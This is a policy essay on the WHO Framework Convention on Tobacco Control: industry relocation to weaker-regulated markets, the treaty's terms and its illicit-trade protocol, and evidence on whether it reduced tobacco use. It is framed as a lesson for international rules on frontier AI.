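# The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control as a Global Answer to Industry Relocation, and What It Implies for Frontier AI

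## How tobacco harm moved abroad and why states wanted a treaty

The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control is a treaty that commits the states that join it to a common set of minimum measures against smoking, including taxes, health warnings and limits on advertising. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, adopted it in May 2003, and it entered into force in February 2005. It was the first treaty WHO had negotiated. In the foreword to the text, WHO (2003) described the treaty as a response to the globalization of tobacco use and listed freer trade, foreign investment, worldwide marketing, and contraband and counterfeit cigarettes as cross-border causes.

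That list reflected a change in where people smoked. In the United States, the share of adults who smoked fell from about 40 percent in the mid-1960s to 29 percent in 1987, according to *Trade and Health Issues* (1990), a study by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency. Smoking was growing elsewhere. Taylor and Bettcher, writing from inside WHO in *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2000), counted 1.25 billion smokers worldwide, some 800 million of them in developing countries. Tobacco was already killing four million people a year. If consumption stayed at the levels of the time, they expected up to 8.4 million deaths a year by 2020, 70 percent of them in developing countries.

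### Three kinds of relocation

Relocation is the movement of a harmful activity to places with weaker rules after other places restrict it. For tobacco, the word covers three things, and a treaty has to deal with each differently.

Most visibly, companies sell more in less regulated countries. Taylor and Bettcher describe the large cigarette companies turning to Latin America in the 1960s, to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand in the 1980s, and to Africa, China and eastern Europe in the 1990s. *The FCTC Turns 10*, a review of the convention's first decade, attributes the turn to poorer markets since the mid-1980s partly to successful tobacco control in rich countries. Tobacco control does seem to be only part of the explanation. The Latin American push began before the United States took cigarette advertising off television in 1971, and companies have reason to expand where incomes are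 rising, whatever their home governments do.

Production or ownership can also move. A company builds a factory abroad, licenses its brands to a state tobacco monopoly, or enters a joint venture with one, often where the government is short of cash. Tariffs and import bans then no longer keep its brands out. Companies made these deals mainly to enter new markets. Rich countries regulated smoking, advertising and packaging far more than manufacturing, so companies had little reason to move factories to escape regulation.

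Finally, advertising and smuggled goods cross into countries with strict rules. Taylor and Bettcher cite an estimate that smugglers moved 355 billion cigarettes a year, a third of all exports, to avoid taxes. Satellite television and sponsored sport carried brand names into countries that restricted advertising. Thailand banned all cigarette advertising in February 1989 and kept nearly all foreign cigarettes out of its shops. Yet its officials showed GAO a list of billboards for American brands, including one at a motor speedway, and GAO's staff saw some of the advertisements themselves.

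### The opening of Asian cigarette markets

One episode shows how the first of these movements came about and how hard it is to measure its effect on health. Until the mid-1980s, state monopolies controlled the cigarette markets in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand, protected by high tariffs, discriminatory taxes and limits on distribution. The monopolies had few competitors and advertised little. American companies had tried for years to enter these markets, and entry became more urgent as their home market shrank. According to GAO, US cigarette consumption fell 17 percent between 1981 and the end of the decade.

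They turned to their government for help. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 allows the US Trade Representative, who leads trade talks, to challenge foreign trade barriers by threatening sanctions. Japan agreed to open its market in 1986, and Taiwan and South Korea had followed by 1988. A case against Thailand began in 1989. Trade officials held that cigarettes were a legal product like any other. Health played no part in the negotiations, although another part of the US government was campaigning against smoking at home and abroad.

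Sales rose quickly in response. The American share of the Japanese market grew from 3 percent to over 13 percent within a few years, and the Los Angeles Times' *'Exporting Death'* reported in 1989 that South Korean imports of US cigarettes had grown ninefold in a year. In the Japanese television district that includes Tokyo, cigarettes rose from 138th place in advertising air time in 1983 to 11th in 1989. The old monopolies responded with similar marketing, and the Korean one introduced brands for women under names such as "Lilac" and "Rose".

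American cigarette sales can rise without any increase in smoking or disease if smokers switch from, say, a Korean brand to an American one. Chaloupka and Laixuthai (1996), in *U.S. Trade Policy and Cigarette Smoking in Asia*, tried to separate brand switching from increased smoking. They pooled yearly data from ten Asian countries and fitted fixed-effects models, which control for lasting differences between countries by using only the changes within each. They then used the results to simulate what the four countries would have consumed had their markets stayed closed. Much of the American gain came from smokers switching brands, but consumption per person in 1991 was also nearly ten percent higher than in the simulated closed markets.

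That figure is the best available for the episode, but it depends on the simulation. Smoking among Japanese men was falling both before and after the market opened, so in Japan the estimate would have to mean a slower decline rather than a rise. Consumption did rise in South Korea and Taiwan, but GAO named rising incomes and more women taking paid work as likely causes alongside the new marketing. GAO also cited a private survey in which smoking among South Korean teenage boys rose from 18.4 to 29.8 percent between 1988 and 1989, and among girls from 1.6 to 8.7 percent. Increases that large in a single year are alarming if real, but they could be partly due to how the survey was done. The simulation's finding also does not automatically apply to other trade openings. *The health impact of trade and investment agreements*, a systematic review, reports it alongside a later comparison of cigarette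 tariffs and consumption in Southeast Asia that found no universal link, although that comparison did not adjust for other influences.

So the opening probably did add to smoking, by much less than the growth in American sales would suggest.

### Why national law was not enough

A government can tax cigarettes, ban advertising and require warnings only on its own territory. The companies' home states could have restricted exports, but a state that did so alone would mostly have shifted sales to foreign rivals. GAO's *International Trade* (1992) found that US federal law instead exempted cigarettes from many of the controls on harmful exports, so packs could leave the country without a health warning.

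The importing states had the legal power to act but not always the bargaining power. In 1989 Japan's finance ministry was considering tighter limits on television advertising. A US trade official, acting at the companies' request, asked it to wait, and the US embassy, in a memorandum, credited the meeting with the ministry's probable decision to phase in the limits over two years. Taiwan wanted to ban cigarette promotions and magazine advertisements, citing a study that found more young people and women smoking since the market opened. American representatives argued against the ban because it would make US brands less competitive. Smuggling is a different problem, because a high tax in one country makes it profitable and the goods may come from a country with little interest in stopping them.

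Cigarette companies denied that any of this called for a treaty. Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012), in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector*, studied internal company documents released through US lawsuits and found the claim that tobacco was "not a 'cross-border' problem". The claim is partly right for ordinary sales, because most of the illness falls in the country where people smoke, and that country can raise its own taxes. It is wrong for smuggling and satellite advertising, and the Japanese and Taiwanese cases suggest that outside pressure could influence even domestic rules. British American Tobacco, one of the largest companies, also questioned WHO's authority to make such a treaty, but two legal analyses it had commissioned concluded that WHO had it.

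### The form of the treaty

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and institutions and leaves the details to later guidelines or protocols. A protocol is a separate treaty under the framework convention that binds only the states that join it. A party is a state that has legally bound itself to a treaty, usually by ratifying it. Signing is a weaker commitment to try in good faith to ratify the treaty and not to undermine its aims in the meantime. The United States signed the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control but never became a party.

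The model for the tobacco treaty came from environmental law. In the 1980s states agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which contained only general obligations, and then on the Montreal Protocol, which set specific limits. World consumption of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer fell from 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to 160,000 tonnes in 1996, and Taylor and Bettcher credit the agreements with part of the fall. This approach appealed to them for tobacco because states could begin with what they already agreed on, and regular meetings of the parties would keep up the pressure to add more.

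WHO's constitution had always given it the power to make treaties, but WHO did not use that power for half a century. Governments regarded health as a domestic matter and smoking as a private choice. WHO's governing body, the World Health Assembly, instead passed resolutions, including 18 on tobacco from 1970 onwards. *Health treaty dilution* (Assunta and Chapman, 2006) judges that many countries could ignore them because they had no legal force. By the late 1990s, the case for a binding treaty was stronger. The science on smoking was firmer than the science behind many environmental treaties, the World Bank had found tobacco control highly cost-effective, and a lawsuit in Minnesota had released some 35 million pages of the tobacco companies' own files.

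### The negotiations

The idea of a treaty came from two American lawyers, Ruth Roemer and Allyn Taylor, who also co-wrote the 2000 article. In May 1995 the World Health Assembly asked WHO's director-general to report on whether an international agreement on tobacco was feasible. Taylor, Roemer and Lariviere (2005) recall in *Origins of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* that some WHO officials resisted at first. The Assembly voted in 1996 to go ahead, but little happened until Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, became director-general in 1998. *The Internationalisation of Tobacco Control, 1950–2010* attributes her decision to prioritise tobacco to the successful US lawsuits and new estimates of deaths from smoking.

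In May 1999 the Assembly set up the bodies that would draft and negotiate the treaty, and 50 countries pledged support in speeches. A working group did the preparatory work, and a public hearing let tobacco companies and growers present their views. Formal talks then opened in Geneva in October 2000 and ended on 1 March 2003, after six sessions under two Brazilian chairmen.

*The world's first international tobacco control treaty* (Gilmore and Collin, 2002), written as the fifth session began, named the Southeast Asian and African states as the main supporters of strong terms. *State Support*, a commentary on global health networks, notes that Canada, Brazil and Thailand also backed the treaty. Gilmore and Collin identified the United States, Japan and Germany, all home to large cigarette companies, as opponents of strong terms. Germany exerted its influence through the European Union, whose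 members had to agree on a shared position and so tended to settle on the weakest. Gilmore and Collin's own institution belonged to an alliance campaigning for the treaty, and the two camps were less distinct than they suggested. A company document cited by Assunta and Chapman lists India, China, Zimbabwe and Malawi, all with significant tobacco industries, among the states that wanted only a broad treaty in 2000. Brazil also had a powerful tobacco industry but supported the treaty. *Brazil and the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* attributes this to a commission of nine ministries that settled the national position before diplomats presented it.

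Japan's role is the best documented. When the talks began, its government owned two-thirds of Japan Tobacco, the world's third-largest international cigarette company. Its delegation grew from 7 people at the first session to 20 at the last. Assunta and Chapman compared the company's statement at the public hearing with the delegation's proposals and the final text. Both the company and the delegation asked for "appropriate" measures that each government could define for itself, and the word appears 62 times in the convention. The first draft required a picture in the health warning on each pack, but the final text made pictures optional. The comparison cannot show that Japan alone caused the changes, since other states wanted similar wording and the negotiators decided by consensus. A Japanese foreign ministry official defended the flexible wording to Assunta, saying that many countries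 could not have ratified the convention without it. This is a serious argument because the industry can still move to any state that stays out of the treaty.

The United States tried once more in late April 2003, asking other governments to reopen the agreed text. Wilkenfeld (2003) denounced the request on behalf of an American anti-smoking group in *U.S. Move to Gut Tobacco Treaty Would Benefit Only the Tobacco Industry*. The Assembly still adopted the convention unanimously on 21 May. It entered into force on 27 February 2005, ninety days after the fortieth state joined.

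### The question for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. If some countries strictly limit it, companies might offer their models in other countries, move development there, or release models there that people in the strict countries can still access. The tobacco case raises the question of whether a treaty setting the same minimum rules for nearly every country could prevent this, and how weak those rules would have to be for nearly every country to accept them.

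## What the convention requires, and where a company can still move

The convention sets a common minimum of measures that each party writes into its own law. Article 2.1 encourages parties to go further, as long as their stricter rules are consistent with the convention and with international law. The convention does not forbid relocation, but it is meant to make relocation less profitable by giving the countries a company might move to rules similar to those of the country that restricted it.

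How well this works depends on how many states join and on how demanding the minimum is. Getting states to join has been easier than setting a demanding minimum. The convention had 180 parties in May 2016, including the European Union, according to a list of ratifications that accompanies WHO's text. The United States, Indonesia, Switzerland and Argentina were not among them.

### How binding the articles are

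In a treaty, "shall" creates a duty, "should" makes a recommendation, and "may" offers an option. Qualifying phrases can weaken a "shall". "As appropriate" lets each government judge how far to act. A government can read "in accordance with national law" either as an instruction to act through its usual legal procedures or as permission to do no more than its existing law allows.

Article 11, on packaging, uses all three verbs. Health warnings "shall" be large, clear and rotating. They "should" cover at least half of the main faces of the pack but "shall" cover no less than 30 percent, and they "may" include pictures. A party can therefore meet the article's mandatory terms on size and design with text-only warnings that cover 30 percent of those faces.

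The other articles relevant to relocation differ just as much. The table below is based on the full text of the convention, which WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, publishes with Vanuatu's ratification law.

| Article | What each party must do | What limits the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, taxes | Report its tobacco tax rates | It only "should" consider health when setting them | None for the taxes |
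| 8, smoke-free places | Protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces, indoor public places and public transport | Applies where the national government already has jurisdiction | None |
| 11, packaging | Require health warnings and stop misleading packs | "In accordance with its national law" | Three years |
| 13, advertising | Ban all advertising, promotion and sponsorship | The party's constitution | Five years |
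| 15, illicit trade | Have packs marked and penalise smuggling | It need only "consider" a tracking system | None |
| 17, livelihoods | Promote other work for tobacco growers and workers | "As appropriate" | None |
| 19, liability | Consider laws on civil and criminal liability | "Where necessary" | None |
| 21, reporting | Report on what it has done | National law on confidentiality | First report within two years |
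| 26, money | Fund its own tobacco-control work | Its own plans and priorities | None |

The convention leaves a large gap on taxes. In Article 6 the parties recognise that taxes reduce smoking, particularly among the young, but they keep their sovereign right to set rates, and the article names no minimum. A party can keep cigarettes very cheap, and so remain an attractive market, without breaching the convention.

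Article 8 is firmer, and a company cannot escape it by moving, because it applies wherever the smokers are. Its main limit is that in federal states where provinces regulate workplaces, the national government only has to promote smoke-free rules at the provincial level.

The Conference of the Parties has adopted eight sets of guidelines, all by consensus, to try to make the vaguer articles more precise. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an American campaign group, argues in *WHO FCTC Overview Guidelines 2026* (2026) that parties must take the guidelines into account when interpreting their duties, because international law obliges states to perform treaties in good faith. That seems right, and governments have successfully relied on the guidelines when defending their rules against legal challenges. But guidelines cannot change a "should" in the treaty into a "shall". An amendment could,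 if three-quarters of the parties voting supported it and two-thirds of all parties then accepted it, but it would bind only the parties that had accepted it.

### Advertising that crosses borders

Article 13 deals most directly with relocation. Each party has five years to take measures towards a comprehensive ban on tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship. Under Article 13.2, the ban must include advertising that originates in the party's territory and reaches people abroad. This makes a party responsible for some of the harm that companies export from its territory, which is unusual in this convention.

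Two exceptions narrow the duty. Article 13.3 lets a party impose restrictions instead if its constitution rules out a comprehensive ban, for example by protecting commercial speech. The rule on outgoing advertising applies only "subject to the legal environment and technical means available". In 2003 that phrase mainly affected satellite television. A government that cannot easily police online advertising can now use it as a fairly good excuse for not doing so.

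Every party must still meet the minimum requirements in Article 13.4. It must prohibit misleading advertising, require health warnings on advertisements and restrict incentives to buy, such as gifts. If it has no comprehensive ban, it must make companies disclose to the authorities what they spend on advertising that remains legal. Within five years it must also ban advertising on radio, television and in print, or restrict it if the constitution prevents a ban. This last rule covers the internet only "as appropriate".

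Under Article 13.7, a party that bans a form of tobacco advertising at home has the sovereign right to ban the same form when it enters from another country, and to impose equal penalties. The article doesn't help the party enforce the ban against an advertiser that has no staff or property on its territory. The party needs the cooperation of the country where the advertising originates to do that. Article 13.8 told the parties to consider a separate protocol on cross-border advertising, but they have never adopted one. The convention's only protocol concerns illicit trade.

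### Jobs, lawsuits and money

A government whose farmers and factory workers depend on tobacco has reason to welcome a company leaving a country with stricter rules. Article 17 is meant to weaken that reason by promoting other livelihoods, and Article 26 lists crop diversification among the activities to support. Richer parties must "promote, as appropriate" the use of aid channels and encourage development banks to help, but no party has to contribute a fixed amount. Poorer countries therefore took on the same measures as rich ones without guaranteed money to pay for them.

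If people harmed in one country could easily sue a manufacturer in another, the manufacturer would gain less by moving. But Article 19, on liability, only preserves whatever access the parties already have to each other's courts, and they help each other in tobacco lawsuits only "as appropriate and mutually agreed". The article also leaves the Conference of the Parties free to develop international approaches. *Global tobacco control conference concludes with decisions on environment liability*, from the campaign group SEATCA, reports that liability was among the subjects of decisions at the conference's eleventh session.

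### What happens when a party falls short

The convention has few means of enforcement. Under Article 27, parties that disagree about what it requires must try to settle the dispute through negotiation, mediation or another peaceful method. Accepting compulsory arbitration is optional, so a party can normally take another to arbitration only if both have declared that they accept it.

Article 30 forbids reservations, the statements by which a state joins a treaty while excluding parts of it, so no country can join without accepting the advertising ban. But phrases such as "in accordance with its constitution" give countries some of the leeway that reservations would have given them.

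Under Article 31, a party may give notice of withdrawal once the convention has bound it for two years. The withdrawal takes effect a year later, so a party is bound for at least three years. A party that leaves the convention also leaves its protocols.

Verification depends on governments' reports about themselves. No inspectors visit, and the convention sets no penalty for a false or missing report. The secretariat, which publishes as WHO FCTC, compiles the reports into a survey of progress. It uses examples that the parties supply and also looks at other data. The survey can embarrass a government, especially where local campaigners use it, but has no formal consequence.

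### What the convention leaves out

WHO says the convention differs from earlier drug treaties by stressing demand reduction as well as supply control. Part IV, which covers supply, has only three articles, on illicit trade, sales to minors and alternative livelihoods. None of them limits how many cigarettes a company may make or export, or where it may invest. Article 18 covers manufacturing, but in it the parties agree only to have "due regard" for the environment and for people's health in relation to the environment.

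The convention also contains no trade measures against non-parties, although some other treaties have them. A party may buy cigarettes from a non-party, sell them to it, or let its companies build factories there. Article 2.1 would allow a party to choose to restrict exports to non-parties, but only in ways consistent with its other international commitments, including trade agreements.

These omissions are defensible, since a country can tax cigarettes, require warnings on them and ban their advertising no matter where they are made. Smuggled cigarettes are the exception, and the parties doubted Article 15 enough to negotiate a second treaty on smuggling.

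### The protocol on illicit trade

Article 15 requires packs to carry a marking that helps a country's officials work out where the packs came from and whether they can be sold legally in that country, such as "Sales only allowed in" followed by the country's name. A party has only to "consider" tracking packs through the supply chain and to "endeavour" to adopt further measures such as licensing, "where appropriate". The convention's *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (2012) made tracking and licensing mandatory for the states that join it.

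The first requirement is a licence, or an equivalent form of official control, for anyone who makes, imports or exports tobacco products or the machines that make them. Where applicable, applicants must give details of their factories, production capacity, bank accounts and intended market. Officials can then compare planned output with likely demand. A factory that sends a small country far more cigarettes than its people could smoke is probably supplying smugglers. Companies in the supply chain must make similar checks on their own customers and report those that break the rules.

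A tracking and tracing system then follows each pack by a unique code that cannot be removed. The code links to a record of where, when and on which machine the pack was made, who first bought it from the manufacturer, and its intended route and country of sale. If police find the pack in the wrong country, they can use the record to see where it left the legal route. A central information point at the secretariat is supposed to let officials in one party request these records from another. The protocol bars governments from delegating their part of the work to the tobacco industry, in line with the convention's Article 5.3.

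The protocol also covers free zones, which customs authorities treat as outside their normal territory for duties and taxes. Companies and smugglers have used them to make cigarettes and to disguise where shipments came from. Parties have three years to effectively control tobacco manufacturing and trade in their free zones.

The Conference of the Parties adopted the protocol in Seoul on 12 November 2012, but it took nearly six years to enter into force. Like the convention, it needed forty states to join. The convention had entered into force just over 21 months after its adoption. The United Kingdom supplied the protocol's fortieth ratification in June 2018, and the protocol entered into force on 25 September 2018. Its first members had until September 2023 to put codes on cigarette packs and until September 2028 to do so for other tobacco products.

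The parties had also agreed to build the worldwide tracking system by September 2023, but they instead asked the secretariat to arrange a stopgap for that date. According to WHO FCTC, officials would exchange information manually through an encrypted messaging system.

The protocol has far fewer parties than the convention. The official record, the United Nations' *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, lists 72, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol To Eliminate Illicit Trade In Tobacco Products* adds Albania, which joined in May 2026. China, South Korea and South Africa signed on the first possible day, in January 2013, but have not ratified. Japan and Indonesia appear on neither list. Indonesia would have to join the convention first, because only the convention's parties can join its protocols.

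Parties have carried out the protocol unevenly. WHO FCTC's *Global progress in implementation of the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade* (2025) covers reports from 46 of the 69 parties that owed one. Of those 46, 80 percent required a licence to make cigarettes and 70 percent put markings on cigarette packs. Only 44 percent required companies to check their business partners, and a third required licensed firms to keep supply in line with demand. Of the parties that marked packs, 56 percent marked those intended for export, or about 18 of the 46, though some of the others may have no cigarette exports to mark. Governments reported these figures themselves, and the third of parties that did not report are unlikely to be doing better.

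Money is also short. *MOP4 at a glance* (2025), a briefing by GATC, a coalition of tobacco-control groups, noted that 17 parties were behind on their payments in April 2025. It also complained that the agenda for the parties' next meeting mainly asked them to note reports and contained few detailed actions.

### What auditors found in the European Union

The protocol ought to work well in the European Union, which has joined as a bloc, has better-funded customs services than most, and runs its own tracking system for legal tobacco products. In September 2026 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's financial watchdog, published *Combating the illicit trade in tobacco in the EU*, which examined the years 2023 to 2025. The auditors visited Belgium, Spain, Poland and Romania and surveyed the other member states.

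The auditors found that illegal production had spread inside the EU, and that authorities had detected factories in almost every member state. Criminal groups had moved production from Ukraine into the EU to shorten their supply chains and get closer to their customers. Sassmannshausen's news report on the audit, *EU Is Failing To Stem Illegal Tobacco Trade And Rising Health Risks* (2026), adds that factories inside the bloc avoid customs checks at its outer border. A typical site lasts two to four months, but its owners can recover the setup cost within weeks.

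This relocation runs in an unexpected direction, towards countries with stricter rules and higher prices. A tracking system does little to stop it because illegal factories never register their packs. Controlling the inputs might do more. The protocol requires licences for trade in cigarette machines, but EU law has no common rules for machines or raw tobacco, and national rules vary widely. Romania, one of eight member states that have not joined the protocol, allowed the sale or auction of seized machines with no effective check on where they went next. Its customs authority told the auditors that uneven penalties across the EU could encourage criminals to move to more lenient countries. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed closer monitoring of raw tobacco, but the proposal leaves out machinery, cigarette paper and filters, and member states had not adopted it by May 2026.

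Cooperation was also patchy. The auditors examined ten seizures in each of the four countries and found signs that officials had shared information with another member state in 14 of the 40, with between two and five in each country. Some of the other seizures may have had no link abroad. No EU body is responsible for monitoring how member states carry out the protocol. The EU's anti-fraud office had set up a group to discuss the protocol with member states, but it last met in January 2019.

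The audit does not show that the protocol failed. The auditors did not estimate how much illegal trade there would have been without it, and they could not say how much there was, because the EU has no reliable independent estimate. The often-cited loss of €13 billion a year in tax revenue comes from outside studies that they treated with caution. They also noted that the ratio of genuine to counterfeit cigarettes in seizures had fallen. Effective controls on legal manufacturers would produce that pattern, but so would growth in counterfeiting. It is safer to conclude that 19 of 27 neighbouring states, with a common market and relatively good resources, still left criminals gaps to choose between.

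The protocol's members have started to look at the problem of inputs. WHO FCTC's *Call for expression* (2026) sought members for a new working group on Article 6.5 of the protocol, which covers whether any key ingredient or part of cigarette production is suitable for control. The group can only make recommendations.

### A company that moves

A hypothetical case shows how these rules work together. A cigarette company is based in country A, which has just banned all tobacco advertising. The company moves its marketing budget to country B and its factory to country C. A and B are parties to both the convention and the protocol, but C has joined neither.

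**The company moves its advertising budget out of A.** Article 13.2 obliges A to stop advertising that originates on its territory, including advertising aimed at other countries. The company therefore cannot run a campaign in B from A, at least where A has the means to prevent it. But it can send the money to a subsidiary in B, which hires a local agency. The convention defines advertising as a form of communication, and a transfer between two branches of a company is hard to classify as communication. The definition of sponsorship, however, covers "any form of contribution" to an event or person if the contribution promotes tobacco. If the head office in A paid for a motor race in B, A would have good grounds to act.

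**The budget arrives in B.** How the company can use it depends mostly on B. If B has a comprehensive ban and enforces it, the company has little to spend the money on. If B joined the convention three years ago, it has two more years to adopt a ban, and until it does, the company can advertise legally with health warnings. If B's constitution prevents a full ban, some advertising may stay legal permanently. In the last two cases, Article 13.4(d) requires B to make the company disclose its spending to the authorities, so officials should see the increase. They may publish the figures or pass them to the Conference of the Parties, but they do not have to.

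If B has missed its deadline, A can raise the matter through diplomatic channels under Article 27, and can go to arbitration if both countries have accepted it. B should also report the failure itself under Article 21. A cannot fine B, and the convention does not authorise A to restrict trade with B in response.

**Advertisements return to A.** People in A begin to see the company's campaign online. Article 13.7 confirms that A may ban it and punish it as severely as domestic advertising. A can fine the company because its head office is still there. If the company had moved its head office too, A would depend on B, which has its own duty under Article 13.2 to stop outgoing advertising as far as its law and technology allow.

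**The factory goes to C.** No article of the convention lets A or anyone else stop the move. Under Article 17, A should promote other work for the people who lose their jobs. The protocol gives A some information and a little control. The company must tell the authorities if it disposes of its machines, and anyone exporting them must have a licence or come under an equivalent control system. The exporter must also ask where the buyer will install them. But these rules are meant to prevent illicit trade, and a lawful factory in C is not illicit trade. Once the machines are in C, neither treaty requires C to license the factory, count its output or put codes on its packs.

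**The cigarettes leave the factory.** If the company ships them legally to A or B, it has gained very little by moving. Article 11 of the convention requires the same warnings on imported packs as on local ones, and the importing country collects its usual taxes. A must also license the importer or control it in some other way, and the packs enter A's tracking system on arrival. The common minimum works best here because it applies at the point of sale.

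Smuggled packs bypass all of that. Under Article 15, A can seize them and prosecute the people who carry them. If the shipment passes through a free zone in B, the protocol obliges B to control it. But A probably can't trace the packs beyond C's border, since C has no duty under either treaty to keep records or answer A's questions.

The company can also sell its cigarettes in C, where C's law sets the rules on advertising, taxes and warnings. A could forbid companies on its territory from supplying C, if its trade commitments permit, but it would probably lose the business to a manufacturer elsewhere. The convention can help with sales inside C only if C joins.

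## The case that the convention reduced tobacco harm worldwide

Supporters of the convention argue that tobacco use became less common in the countries where companies were looking for new customers, and that the treaty helped cause the decline. Both claims could be true even if the treaty left gaps that companies could use. The decline is fairly well established, but the treaty's contribution is harder to show because almost every country joined within a few years, leaving few others for comparison.

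### Tobacco use in rich and poor countries

The main evidence for the first part is WHO's *Global report on trends in prevalence of tobacco use 2000–2024* (2025). Among people aged 15 and over, prevalence, the share who use tobacco, fell from 33.1 percent in 2000 to 19.5 percent in 2024. WHO drew on 2,034 national surveys from 166 countries, which hold 97 percent of the world's population, and adjusted for differences in age structure.

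| Countries by income | Prevalence in 2000 | Prevalence in 2024 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 34.6% | 19.7% | 43% |
| Upper-middle | 27.5% | 21.5% | 22% |
| Lower-middle | 45.3% | 20.4% | 55% |
| Low | 21.9% | 12.1% | 45% |
| World | 33.1% | 19.5% | 41% |

The prevalence of tobacco use fell in every country income group. If restrictions in rich countries had simply pushed tobacco use elsewhere, prevalence should have risen in poorer countries as it fell in rich ones. It fell fastest in lower-middle-income countries, where companies looking for growing markets and weak rules might be expected to go. The slow decline in upper-middle-income countries looks more like relocation, but that group includes China, which has about a third of the world's smokers. State-owned companies sell most of the tobacco there, so foreign companies moving in can explain little of the country's smoking.

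These figures count against the simplest version of the relocation claim. They do not rule out a weaker version, in which marketing by international companies slowed the decline. They also do not measure how many cigarettes each smoker consumes.

WHO's definition of tobacco use also affects the figures. They include chewing tobacco and snuff, and of the 435 million users in lower-middle-income countries in 2024, only 163 million smoked cigarettes. The steep fall in those countries may therefore partly reflect lower use of products that the international cigarette companies never took there. The figures exclude e-cigarettes, so a smoker who switches to them completely counts as having given up tobacco. PAHO's *WHO tobacco trends report* (2025), a statement from WHO's office for the Americas, puts the number of people who vape at more than 100 million. Most of the adults among them live in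 high-income countries, so the omission probably improves those countries' figures most.

### The pace of decline before and after the treaty

WHO's figures do not show the faster decline in tobacco use that might be expected if the convention had reduced it. Prevalence fell by 11.3 percent between 2000 and 2005, almost entirely before the convention entered into force. Over the next three five-year periods, it fell by 10.8, 10.4 and 10.0 percent. Had the pace of 2000 to 2005 continued, prevalence would have been about 20.5 percent in 2020, slightly below the 21.1 percent that WHO estimates.

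Supporters have two reasonable replies, though the figures cannot confirm either. The people most willing to quit may do so first, in which case keeping the decline in smoking steady is an achievement. And some governments acted while the treaty was still under negotiation, so 2005 is an imprecise starting point for measuring its effect.

WHO's prevalence estimates could not reveal a sudden change. Most countries run surveys only every few years and ask different questions of different age groups, so WHO fits a statistical model that draws a trend line for each country through whatever surveys exist. Suppose prevalence in a country stays at 30 percent until 2005 and then falls to 24 percent by 2015. If the only surveys are from 2000 and 2015, a straight line between them gives 28 percent for 2005. The line would show a two-point fall before the treaty, when prevalence was actually flat, and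 a four-point fall afterwards instead of six.

WHO also recalculates the whole series in each edition as new surveys arrive. In 2021, *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* put the peak in the number of tobacco users at 2018, but in WHO's 2025 edition the number falls steadily from 2000. So both the long decline and the lack of a visible break in it are weak evidence about whether the treaty worked.

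### Falling shares and rising numbers

In WHO's African Region, prevalence fell by 47 percent between 2000 and 2024, from 17.9 percent to 9.5 percent, but the number of users rose from 59 million to 65 million. These figures imply that the adult population slightly more than doubled, so prevalence would have had to fall by slightly more than half to keep the number of users level. The calculation is approximate because WHO adjusts prevalence for age but not the number of users.

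If prevalence had stayed at 17.9 percent, the region would have had about 120 million users in 2024 instead of the estimated 65 million. That is a real gain, but we cannot attribute all of it to the treaty, because prevalence had already fallen to 15.4 percent by 2005. WHO also warns that the region's survey systems are fragile and that new data could change the estimate.

Prevalence is the fairer test of a tobacco policy, since health ministries do not control population growth. But the number of smokers also matters, because it affects how many people hospitals have to treat. It matters for relocation too, because a company can find a growing market even in a country where tobacco control is working.

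The number of tobacco users worldwide fell from 1.38 billion in 2000 to 1.20 billion in 2024. *A cross-national analysis of demographic variation in daily smoking across 22 countries* cites separate estimates that cover only smoking. In those, the number of smokers rose from 0.99 billion in 1990 to 1.14 billion in 2019, although prevalence fell by 29.5 percent. Whether the world has fewer users than before the treaty therefore depends partly on which products and years one compares.

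### Countries that adopted the strongest measures

If the convention's measures work, smoking should have fallen most where governments adopted the most of them. *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention* (Gravely, Giovino and colleagues, 2017) tested this in 126 countries, using five measures: taxes, smoke-free places, pack warnings, advertising bans and help with quitting. A country scored a point for a measure only if it met WHO's highest standard, which is well above the treaty's minimum. For example, taxes had to make up at least 75 percent of the price of the most popular cigarettes, and warnings had to include pictures and cover an average of half the front and back of the pack. The paper compared the change in each country's score between 2007 and 2014 with the change in its smoking prevalence between 2005 and 2015.

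Each extra measure was associated with a fall in prevalence of 1.57 percentage points. Adjusting for region, income and whether the country was a party to the convention reduced the figure to 0.94 points (95 percent confidence interval, 0.13 to 1.76). Measured relative to each country's starting level, the adjusted fall was 3.2 percent per measure and was not statistically significant.

The average country added about 0.8 of a measure, while average prevalence fell by 2.55 percentage points. Even if the adjusted association is entirely causal, the new measures explain only about 0.75 points, or 30 percent, of that fall. This estimate could be too low, because weaker versions of the measures were not counted and may still have helped. It could also be too high, because a decline in smoking can itself make strict laws easier to pass. The prevalence figures were also WHO's modelled estimates,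 with the problems described above.

The study is weaker evidence for the treaty than for the measures. Being a party had no separate association with the fall in smoking, and strong measures appeared to work about equally well in parties and non-parties. Gravely and colleagues respond that the treaty has its effect earlier, by making governments more likely to adopt strong measures. Among the 116 parties, the number with taxes at the highest standard rose from 3 to 28. None of the ten non-parties reached that standard, but ten countries are too few for a firm comparison.

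*Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures* (Hiilamo and Glantz, 2021) found that countries that had been parties to the convention for longer were more likely to have smoking bans and pictorial warnings by 2018 or 2019, after accounting for each country's income, state capacity and policies before it joined. Supporters also point to Indonesia, which never joined. According to *FCTC ratification, smoking prevalence, and GDP per capita*, smoking among Indonesians aged 10 to 18 rose from 7.2 percent in 2013 to 9.1 percent in 2018. Both comparisons are hard to interpret because governments keen on tobacco control were probably quicker to join, and a powerful tobacco industry could keep a country out of the treaty and also keep its people smoking.

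### Before and after ratification

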